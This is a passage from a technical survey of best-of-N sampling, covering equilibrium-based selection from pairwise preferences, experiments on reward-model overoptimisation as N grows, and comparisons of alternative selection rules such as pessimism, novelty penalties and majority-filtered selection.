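Best-of-Nash treats the comparisons as a two-player game and uses a linear program to find the mixture of candidates with the highest guaranteed win rate against any single candidate. The system draws its response from this mixture. The time to solve the program grows roughly as N^3.5, and this computation is in addition to that needed for the comparisons.

Nash Mirror Descent, the other method of Hosseini and colleagues, replaces the linear program with repeated updates:

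1. Start with equal weights on all N candidates.
2. Calculate each candidate's average chance of beating the current mixture.
3. Multiply each candidate's stored weight by the exponential of that chance divided by β, then rescale the weights to add up to one.
4. Apply the same multiplication to a copy of the new weights, and use the result as the next mixture.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally return the average of all the mixtures.

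Step 4 estimates the next round by treating the candidates' chances of winning as about the same as in the current one. β controls the size of each update. In the second dinner table, with β = 2, the first round raises curry from 33.3% to 35.0% because it has the best average. The omelette rises to 34.4% and salad falls to 30.6%. As curry gains weight, the omelette becomes more likely to beat the mixture, so the updates begin to favour the omelette. In a cycle, weight can keep shifting between candidates in this way, so the method averages over rounds.

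### The guarantee and its lower bound

Hosseini and colleagues use the duality gap to measure how far a policy is from equilibrium. For preferences of this kind, the gap is twice the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy, minus one. A gap of 0.3 means the strongest opponent wins 65% of the time, and a gap of zero means no opponent wins more than half the time.

Their bound depends on the oracle's error ε, the root-mean-square error of its probabilities on random pairs of reference responses, and on universal coverage C, the highest coverage value of any policy. If N is at least 4C·log(2/ε), they prove that

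duality gap of Best-of-Nash ≤ 3 · ε · C

For Nash Mirror Descent, the factor is 5 instead of 3. With ten equally likely responses, C is 10. If ε is 0.01, the theorem requires 212 draws and guarantees that no opponent beats Best-of-Nash more than 65% of the time. For Nash Mirror Descent, no opponent wins more than 75% of the time after 113 rounds of updates.

The proof first shows that an opponent restricted to the sampled candidates can gain only from the oracle's errors, because the mixture is an equilibrium under the oracle's preferences. Those errors are small on average over pairs sampled from the reference model, but the players may choose the pairs with the largest errors far more often than the reference model does, which introduces the factor C. The proof then uses rejection sampling to show that the candidates almost certainly include the strongest opponent's response.

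No algorithm can do much better. To prove this, Hosseini and colleagues construct two worlds in which the oracle gives identical answers but different responses are best. Take ten equally likely responses and an oracle with ε = 0.01. The oracle reports that response 1 beats each of the others 53.5% of the time and that all other pairs are even. This is correct in both worlds except for one pair:

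- In world A, response 1 actually beats response 2 60.6% of the time.
- In world B, response 1 beats response 2 only 46.5% of the time, so response 2 is the better choice.

The oracle is off by about seven percentage points on this pair in both worlds. Because only one of the 45 pairs has an error, the root-mean-square error is only one point. An algorithm that rarely returns response 1 loses to it in world A, while one that usually returns it loses to response 2 in world B. The best compromise is to return response 1 half the time, but some opponent still wins at least 51.8% of the time in one of the worlds. More samples do not help, because the algorithm already has all the information the oracle can provide.

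In general, this argument gives a minimum gap of ε·C/(2√2). The upper bound for Best-of-Nash is about 8.5 times larger. Both bounds scale the same way with error and coverage, but they leave a wide range for the actual gap. The lower bound applies only when ε is at most √2/(3K), where K is the number of equally likely responses. This condition holds in every case where the upper bound is below 1 and therefore informative.

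Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with reward-based selection, where the best achievable regret grows with the square root of one comparator's coverage, and conclude that general preferences are fundamentally harder. Part of the difference comes from the stricter goal, since the duality gap covers every possible opponent rather than a single comparator.

### Why the guarantee does not reach real responses

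Universal coverage is a demanding condition. The policy with the highest coverage value always returns the reference model's rarest response, so C is one divided by that response's probability. If the reference model has K equally likely responses, C is K, and the theorem requires more than K draws.

The theorem requires considerably more draws to give a meaningful guarantee. Its bound is below 1 only if ε is less than 1/(3K), which makes the required N greater than 4K·log(6K), or more than 2,500 draws for 100 equally likely responses. In the example with ten responses, the chance that 212 draws miss any of them is about two in a billion. The theorem therefore covers cases where the draws almost certainly include every response the model can write.

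If all responses are equally likely, the guarantee at N = 64 is informative only when there are at most four of them. A chatbot has far more possible responses. If one possible answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each token a probability of one half, C is at least 10³⁰.

Some of this limitation is unavoidable, because the duality gap is measured against all opponents, including those that always return a rare response. If one response in 50 beats all the others, a system that has not sampled it will lose to a policy that always returns it. A guarantee that does not depend on the rarest response would have to exclude such opponents or limit how far they can depart from the reference model.

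Hosseini and colleagues used up to 64 draws in most comparisons and 128 in one, far too few for the theorem to apply to ordinary text. The improvements they measured must therefore depend on preferences being easier to satisfy than in the worst case, which fits with how often they found a Condorcet winner.

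## Experiments on what happens as N grows

A larger N can make the average answer worse only if the scorer is imperfect. Theory alone can't establish how often this happens with real reward models, or at what N. Measuring it requires the true quality of hundreds or thousands of responses to each prompt, far more than people can judge. Some researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges, while others use tasks whose answers a program can check.

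### A large reward model as the judge

Most later work starts from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, always preferring the response with the higher gold score. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated the responses, best-of-N selected among them by proxy score, and the gold model scored the selected responses.

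The proxy score of the selected responses kept rising with N, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The fitted curve for the gold score is

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and zero is the reference model's average score. α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimisation takes the gain away. The researchers chose this formula from results for N up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). Only then did they run best-of-N up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the new results well.

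The KL values come from the continuous formula, log N − (N − 1)/N, so d serves here simply as another scale for N.

### Where the curve peaks

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β), where KL = α²/(4β²)

The peak height is α²/(4β), half of what the initial slope alone would give at that d. (A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/(2β), which is the position of the peak.) The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

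For large N, the KL divergence is about log N − 1, so the best N is roughly exp(1 + α²/(4β²)). The exponential makes the best N sensitive to the quality of the reward model. For example, if a curve peaks at 4 nats, the best N is about 150, but if α/β were 10% higher, the best N would be about 340.

The peak is also very broad. On the curve that peaks at N = 150, best-of-4 achieves 64% of the maximum gain and best-of-15 achieves 89%. Past the peak, best-of-1,500 still achieves 93% and best-of-60,000 achieves 66%. The score would not fall back to the reference model's average until N reached about 24 million. If the curve has this shape, a designer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by choosing a small N and saves most of the compute.

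### Reward-model size and training data

α and β change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy reward model's parameter count. β falls as the model grows, which on its own raises the peak and moves it to a larger N. These smooth trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold score for reward models of different sizes.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β did not follow as clear a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to selection, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

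When a 6-billion-parameter reference model wrote the responses instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, the responses were better before selection, and selection improved them less. The gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning against the proxies also made the gold score rise and then fall, but both the rise and the fall took far more KL divergence than with best-of-N. The KL divergence at which best-of-N peaks is therefore a poor guide to when reinforcement learning should stop. The two methods looked more alike when plotted by proxy score.

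### Repeating the experiment with newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Another Qwen3 model generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy, the researchers tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. They varied the amount of training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

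When the labels contain no noise, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explains 97–99% of the variation in this peak score. The score therefore grows slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm from 2.5 to 3.6, and another tenfold increase would add only 0.3. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula.

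According to the paper's theory, the KL budget should also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is close to log N, the recommended N grows roughly as a power of the number of comparisons. A designer who collects more comparisons can therefore draw more samples and get better ones.

Real labels are noisy, unlike those in the OpenAI experiment. In some runs, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* drew the labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them. The peak score still followed the same trend, with a looser fit. However, *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% label noise, about the level of disagreement among real annotators, made best-of-N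 worse beyond N = 16. A reward model trained on human labels may therefore peak at a much smaller N than one trained on the same number of perfectly consistent labels.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

A synthetic judge can score 60,000 responses to a prompt and always gives the same response the same score, which makes it possible to fit α and β. But one of OpenAI's own examples shows how the judge differs from a person.

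The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returns the right answer, a sponge, which has a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returns a description of a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returns a remark about potholes (0.55). Scores for a single prompt can thus differ greatly from the smooth average curve. The gold model also scores the pothole answer above the sponge, and few people who knew the riddle would agree.

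Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting excludes any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models' scores are correlated with one another. If the gold and proxy models both overrate long answers, for example, selecting for length will look like a real improvement. True quality could then start to decline at a smaller N than the measured scores indicate.

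There is little direct evidence from people. WebGPT's 68% win rate with human judges shows that selection still helped at N = 64, but it doesn't show whether a smaller N would have done better.

### Finding a correct answer and selecting it

If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check each response against it without a judge. Researchers can then measure separately how often the N samples include a correct answer and how often best-of-N returns one.

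If a fraction p of the reference model's responses to a problem are correct, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This quantity cannot fall as N grows. It equals the accuracy of best-of-N with a perfect checker, so it is an upper limit on the accuracy with any real checker.

Suppose p is 10%, and a checker passes every correct answer but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. The system returns a random answer from those that pass. Of every 1,000 samples, 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones pass. Once N is large enough that something nearly always passes, the returned answer is correct 69% of the time. At N = 10, pass@N is 65% and the accuracy of the returned answer is 55%. At N = 100, pass@N is above 99.99%, but accuracy has levelled off at 69%.

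The gap is wider on hard problems. If only 1% of samples are correct, the same checker passes about five wrong answers for every correct one, and accuracy levels off at 17%. At large N, average pass@N grows mostly because the model occasionally solves hard problems like this one. The checker is also most likely to pass a wrong answer on these problems.

A reward model gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, so best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) measured this in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, using responses that Brown and colleagues released with *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling. The dataset contains 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, covering school and competition mathematics, formal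 proofs and programming. Yano and colleagues scored these responses with six reward models that rank highly on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and simulated best-of-N 1,000 times at each N.

In the plotted examples, Pass@N rose quickly as N grew, while best-of-N accuracy often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell, so the gap between the two often widened. In some settings accuracy peaked and then declined, particularly often with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

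The score distributions may explain this. Correct responses had a higher average score than wrong ones on 89% of problems, so a reward model that looks only moderately good can still help when N is small. But the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out. When N is large, selection depends only on the highest scores, so a few wrong answers with exceptionally high scores can be chosen most of the time.

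How soon this happens depends heavily on the spread. If both groups of scores follow normal distributions, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

N = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers differ by 2, and the correct answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1. The estimated turning point is about 3,000 samples if the wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and 7 samples if their standard deviation is 2. The formula gives the rough scale of the turning point, not the exact best N, and it ignores how many of the samples are correct.

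Even when the probability of selecting a correct answer approaches 1 as N grows, it does so slowly. The probability that N samples include no correct answer shrinks exponentially with N, but with normally distributed scores, the probability of selecting a wrong answer shrinks no faster than roughly a power of N. A pass@N curve therefore poorly predicts how well a deployed system will perform.

### Whether newer reward models still have a peak

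With an imperfect reward model, true quality does not have to peak and then decline as N grows. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that errors that leave the ranking unchanged do no harm. Other errors can make true quality fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested for a decline as N grows. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers per problem on 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and on school word problems (GSM8K), then scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer as usual, none of the curves had a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

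They also analysed PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, clear failures were rare and occurred mostly on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. The table gives the main results, with the loss measured from the best N to the largest N tested.

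| Task | Reward model | Largest N | Best N | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Skywork Qwen3-4B | 256 | 256 | none |
| MATH-500 | Tulu-3 8B | 256 | 64 | 0.5 (within the noise) |
| MATH-500, question removed | Tulu-3 8B | 256 | 4 | 6.0 |
| MBPP+ | Eurus-RM-7B | 32 | 2 | 5.9 |
| MBPP+ | Nemotron-340B | 32 | 1 | 7.6 |
| MBPP+ | Starling-7B | 32 | 1 | 16.5 |
| MBPP+ | InternLM2-7B | 32 | 1 | 17.1 |

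With three of these reward models, best-of-N produced worse code on average than a single sample for every N above 1. One of the three has 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent this. Quality also fell far more steeply than in the OpenAI experiment, where using ten times the best N reduced it only slightly.

In the Tulu experiments, the best N fell from 64 to 4 when the reward model received the answers without the questions. The highest-scoring 1% of responses were then correct less often than the average response, and at N = 64 almost half of the selected answers come from that top 1%. The missing questions do not fully explain the failure, because the decline in accuracy was too small to distinguish from noise when Gui, Shao and colleagues kept the usual chat format and only masked the question. They suspect that the change of format contributed. A team could cause the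 same problem in deployment by sending text to a reward model in the wrong template.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response, that a reward model orders correctly. It was almost as good at predicting where a smaller N would help as a statistic computed only from the top-scoring responses. But in one simulation, performance declined as N grew even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

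Older reward models do worse. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* scored 512 responses to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model from 2023. For all three language models, the score of the selected answer kept rising as N grew, while accuracy peaked and then fell. In the strongest test case, Qwen3.5-4B, N = 256 often gave lower accuracy than N = 1.

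Selection improves accuracy less when the language model is already strong. With two samples, selection matters only when one is correct and the other wrong. If each sample is correct with probability p, and the reward model picks the correct one from such a pair with probability a, going from N = 1 to N = 2 changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). With a = 80%, the gain is 15 percentage points when half of the samples are correct, but under 3 points when 95% are. A reward model that was useful for an older language model may therefore add little to a stronger successor, and its errors at large N can more easily outweigh the gain.

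The peak still exists, but its position varies. It can lie at N = 1 or 2 for a reward model that scores code badly, and beyond 256 for a good one on mathematics. The Skywork model whose accuracy was still rising at N = 256 is also the main exception to Yano and colleagues' finding that wrong answers have more widely spread scores than correct ones. A designer has to measure the curve for each combination of task, language model and reward model.

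### How far the measured curves extend

Checkable tasks measure real correctness instead of relying on a synthetic judge, but they cover a narrow kind of quality. An answer to a maths problem is right or wrong, while two pieces of advice may differ in tone, length or tact, and a reward model's errors on those qualities may behave differently at large N. The lack of a decline on MATH-500 and the decline on MBPP+ are therefore both weak evidence about whether a chatbot's answers become less helpful as N grows.

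The number of stored responses also limits what an experiment can detect. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that reward model flaws affecting only the top fraction δ of responses can change the accuracy of best-of-N by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. A flaw affecting only the top 1 in 10,000 responses can lower accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points at N = 256, which an experiment with 500 problems could easily miss. At N = 10,000, the same flaw could lower accuracy by up to 63 points.

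## Experiments comparing selection rules

When the scorer is imperfect, plain best-of-N may improve up to some N and get worse beyond it. A new selection rule can then beat best-of-N only because the researchers chose too large an N for the baseline. In a fair test, researchers give both rules the same candidates and run best-of-N at the N where it performs best. Few published comparisons do this in every experiment, but several report enough results to show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of N.

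### A pessimistic rule against best-of-8,192

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism, their rule for limiting the damage from reward-model errors. The rule never returns a response that scores below a threshold, and it reweights the others in proportion to how far they exceed it. A parameter β determines the threshold, and a larger β makes selection weaker.

The researchers generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and repeatedly drew subsets to test both rules. The tasks were school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and college-level multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry (from MMLU). Four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters scored the responses. The main tables fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N but use the best β for pessimism, so they compare a tuned rule with an untuned baseline.

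The results below are for the language model Mistral-7B. Each number is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, so +50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%.

| Task and rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| MATH, pessimism | +10.3 | +46.2 | +129.6 | +91.4 |
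| MATH, best-of-8,192 | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

The tables cover four language models and contain 44 comparisons of this kind. Pessimism did better in 28 and best-of-N in 15, with one tie. Pessimism led in 20 of 22 cases with the two smaller reward models, but best-of-N led in 14 of 22 with the two larger ones, even without a tuned N. Many of the differences are within statistical error, but best-of-N's lead on GSM8K with Mistral-7B and ArmoRM is well outside it.

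Using a better reward model improved accuracy more than using a better selection rule. With OASST, the OpenAssistant reward model from 2023, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than a single sample in nine of 11 cases. Pessimism prevented most of this loss, but its accuracy was still within 5% of a single sample's in eight of the 11. Plain best-of-8,192 with Llama-RM improved accuracy in all 11 cases, by at least 1.7 times as much as pessimism did with either of the smaller reward models. Llama-RM also beat the larger ArmoRM on MATH with every language model tested, so size alone does not explain its advantage.

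Huang and colleagues report that properly tuned best-of-N and pessimism perform similarly in these tests, which their theory may explain. Pessimism has a provable advantage only when the target policy's largest density ratio is much higher than its average one. If the target returns correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model does, every correct answer has the same density ratio, so the largest and the average are equal. The researchers expect a bigger difference on tasks where quality is more finely graded, such as proofs judged on their reasoning as well as their answer. They also compared the rules on open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but with 128 questions and few repetitions, the results were too noisy to separate the rules.

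### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Because reward models are less reliable on responses unlike their training data, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the scores of such responses:

adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The prediction error comes from a second, smaller network. Yu and colleagues train it on typical responses from the language model to predict the reward model's activations at an intermediate layer. The network predicts these activations well for familiar responses and badly for unusual ones, so a large error suggests that the score may be unreliable. Training requires prompts but no human labels. Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model.

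Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 responses per problem, and OASST scored them. The second network was trained only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent at each rule's best N and at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model: best N | Reward model: N = 512 | With penalty: best N | With penalty: N = 512 | Penalty only: best N | Penalty only: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
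| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

At N = 512, adding the penalty raises accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 percentage points, but the gain is only 3.3 points when each rule uses its best N. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gain falls from 9.3 points to 1.2. The confidence intervals at the best N overlap on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, so only the GSM8K improvement is clear. Yu and colleagues also report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5% on GSM8K. The 15.5% figure matches a comparison of the penalized rule at its best N with best-of-N at N = 512.

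The penalty alone, without the reward score, gave the best results on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. This is surprising because nothing in its training indicates which answers are correct. Formatting may explain part of the result. The prompt asks for the final answer in a set form, and Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the form. The penalty favours responses that look familiar, including those in the expected format. Many BigBench-Hard questions are yes/no or multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below guessing and suggests that the grader often rejected the selected answers because of their form. A baseline that first discarded badly formatted responses would show how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning.

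In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. One long response halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, gets 50, and ignores the required format. The reward model ranked this response first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

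The method works only if the network predicts the reward model's own activations. When Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network as the target instead, the penalty never raised accuracy at the best N. A second network that predicted the activations more accurately made selection slightly worse, apparently because it also predicted them well for unusual responses.

Yu and colleagues support the method with a simplified model in which the score is the sum of true quality and an irrelevant component, both normally distributed and independent. If the two have equal variance, plain best-of-N achieves 1/√2, or about 71%, of the improvement possible with a perfect scorer, whatever N is. With a suitable penalty, the share approaches 100% as N grows. The model shows why a penalty can help, but it doesn't reproduce the decline in the experiments, because its true quality under plain best-of-N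 keeps rising with N.

Block also co-wrote the paper on InferenceTimePessimism. The later paper describes that rule as too conservative and says it struggles to beat best-of-N at the best N. Yu and colleagues compared the penalty with InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and found the penalty more robust at large N. Combining it with any of these rules gave about the same stability as using it alone, so the choice of rule mattered less once they corrected the scores.

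### Adapting to the distribution of scores

A fixed rule may optimize too hard on some prompts and too little on others. Suppose raising N from 1 to 64 increases accuracy from 50% to 80% on half of the prompts and lowers it from 50% to 20% on the rest. Both settings average 50%, but choosing the better one for each prompt gives 65%.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to capture this kind of gain by adjusting the selection rule to the scores of each prompt's candidates. They pick a candidate at random with probability proportional to

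[1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

where r is the score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weight is a linear function of the score. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 0.9 is about 55 times as likely as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.7 times as likely under the linear one.

The method sets α for each prompt as follows:

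1. Sort the candidates by score and take the top K, where K is about √N.
2. Calculate how far each of these scores, and the next one down, falls short of 1.
3. For each of the top K, take the logarithm of the next candidate's shortfall divided by its own. The average of these logarithms is κ.
4. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, usually the median κ across prompts.

For example, if K = 2 and the three highest scores are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, κ is about 1.04. With κ₀ = 0.1, α is 1.91, close to the linear rule. Scores of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 give a κ of about 0.02 and an α of 1.16, close to soft best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues argue that strong selection is worthwhile when high scores are rare, because a cautious rule would seldom return them. When many candidates score near the maximum, strong selection gains less and reward-model errors matter more. They call the second case "heavy-tailed",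 although the term more often describes rare, extreme scores.

κ can be high either because a prompt has many good responses or because the reward model gives high scores to many bad ones. This ambiguity may be tolerable, since caution does little harm in the first case. The estimate of κ is also noisy when there are few candidates. Hsu and colleagues warn of high variance below about 50 samples, so adaptation is unreliable at the small values of N where best-of-N gets most of its improvement.

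The researchers tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU with three language models and the same four reward models as Huang and colleagues, for N from 1 to 1,024. As N grew, the accuracy of plain and soft best-of-N often peaked and then declined, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peaks than the pessimistic rule and avoided the decline. The curves cover the whole range of N, so readers can compare Best-of-Tails with best-of-N at its peak as well as at N = 1,024. The researchers stress the method's stability at large N, but a designer could also avoid the decline by choosing a smaller N.

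The pessimistic rule may have been at a disadvantage because Hsu and colleagues write InferenceTimePessimism as a linear rule, without the threshold that Huang and colleagues use. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, the original rule never returns a response scoring below about 0.55. The linear rule can never make a candidate scoring 0.9 more than 1.8 times as likely as one scoring 0.5, however small λ is. If the experiments used this form, its performance would have levelled off early even with a perfect reward model.

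A further test on 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for human preferences, gave similar results. As in the OpenAI experiment, a second reward model scored the responses in place of human raters, so the test would miss any errors that both reward models share.

### Agreement between candidates

If 200 out of 500 responses to a maths problem reach the same answer, their agreement is evidence for that answer, whatever its reward score. Majority voting returns the most common answer and needs no scorer. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement with reward scores by discarding every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of the samples, then returning the remaining answer with the highest reward.

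They tested it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the mathematical reward model AceMath-7B-RM. On MATH-500, with N fixed at 500, the results were:

| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.003 | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |

With 500 samples, α = 0.003 removes only answers that occur once, but this recovers 2.4 of the 3.8 points between best-of-N and the best version of the new rule. The way Di and colleagues calculated rewards probably contributes to this. For both rules, they grouped equivalent answers and gave each group the average score of its responses. Averaging reduces the noise in a common answer's score but can't do so for an answer that occurs once, so rare answers are more likely to have extreme scores.

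Majority voting did better than best-of-N here without using a reward model. The new rule's lead over majority voting, 87.4% against 86.4%, is a difference of five problems and depends on using the α that worked best on this test set. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, majority voting did poorly at every N. Best-of-N tended to get worse between N = 100 and N = 2,000, while Best-of-Majority was more stable and led from N = 200 upwards. The competition has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points.

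Counting identical answers doesn't work for essays or advice, where every response is different. A 2024 method by Jinnai and colleagues, based on minimum Bayes risk, instead adds a bonus to each candidate's reward for its average similarity to the other candidates, so an unusual response needs a higher reward to win. This discourages the same outliers as Yu and colleagues' penalty, but without training another network. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method improved on best-of-N as N grew, but object that the computation it needs rises with the square of N. Comparing all pairs of 512 candidates takes 130,816 similarity calculations.

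### Pairwise comparisons and LLM judges

Hosseini and colleagues tested Best-of-Nash, their equilibrium rule for pairwise comparisons, on 100 prompts each from TLDR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). They sampled 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a preference model of the same size to compare them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged each selected response against the dataset's reference answer. The table gives win rates in per cent.

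| Dataset | Single sample | Borda winner | Nash Mirror Descent | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 73.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 45.7 | 46.7 | 48.8 |

Best-of-Nash improves on a single sample by 11 to 25 points. Almost all of this improvement comes from having 64 candidates and a useful preference model. Returning the Borda winner, the candidate with the highest average preference, is simpler and achieves 88% to 96% of the improvement.

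The two rules return the same response in the 73.8% of samples where the Borda winner is also a Condorcet winner, so any difference must come from the other 26.2%. If the rules return different responses on about 26 of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference in win rate could be as high as five points. The measured differences of 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 points are therefore too small to tell whether computing the equilibrium helps.

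In a separate experiment, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary reward-based best-of-N. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model on the same HelpSteer2 data. With 128 candidates per prompt, the win rates were 47% for a single sample, 64% for best-of-N and 68% for Best-of-Nash. The experiment changed both the model and the selection rule, so the four-point lead could come from the preference model, the Nash rule or both. Selecting the Borda winner with the same preference model would separate the two effects. Best-of-Nash also needed 8,128 comparisons per prompt, while best-of-N needed 128 scores. If this test also used 100 prompts, the standard error of each win rate could be nearly five points.

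Both experiments used a fixed N, but there is little sign that this hurt the baseline as it did on GSM8K. On TLDR, the win rate of Best-of-Nash rose steadily up to N = 64. Preference models with 0.4 billion and 8 billion parameters gave similar results there. The choice of language model made more difference, with Mistral-Instruct doing best and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model clearly worst.

The judge is another source of uncertainty. It had to choose one response each time, and the researchers ran each comparison in both orders, recording a draw if the verdicts disagreed. In an additional HelpSteer2 test with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 43% of Best-of-Nash's comparisons ended in a draw because the judge's choice changed with the order of the responses. Counting these cases as draws removes a consistent bias towards one position, but a difference of a few points may still depend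 on which judge the researchers use. Reversing the order also does not correct for biases that the judge shares with the model that selected the responses.

### Tuning N instead of changing the rule

Tuning N on a stored pool of responses requires prompts for which the designer can measure true quality, but not a new selection rule. If the best N is small, tuning also reduces the compute needed to answer each later question.

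The number of prompts limits the precision of this comparison. Suppose the designer compares N = 16 with N = 512, and only one of the two settings gives a correct answer on 20% of prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 4.5 points, so a drop as large as the one Yu and colleagues found on GSM8K, nearly eight points, would be barely detectable. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.4 points. Averaging over many subsets of each pool reduces the error from sampling responses, but not the error from having few prompts.

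The alternative rules also need tuning. InferenceTimePessimism still over-optimises somewhat if β is too small, and Best-of-Tails needs values for λ, K and κ₀. In practice, though, a poor setting can do less damage with these rules. In Yu and colleagues' GSM8K experiment at N = 512, accuracy was between 80% and 81% with a penalty weight of 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 71% without the penalty. A designer who can't measure true quality on the prompts that matter, or who expects those prompts to change, may value this robustness more than a small improvement at the best N.

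Softening the selection is a weaker safeguard. Yu and colleagues describe Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson as a limited improvement over best-of-N, probably because best-of-N already keeps the KL divergence low, at most 5.2 nats even at N = 512. Best-of-Poisson also still relies on the reward model's ranking, including its mistakes.

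## Best-of-N in training pipelines and deployed systems

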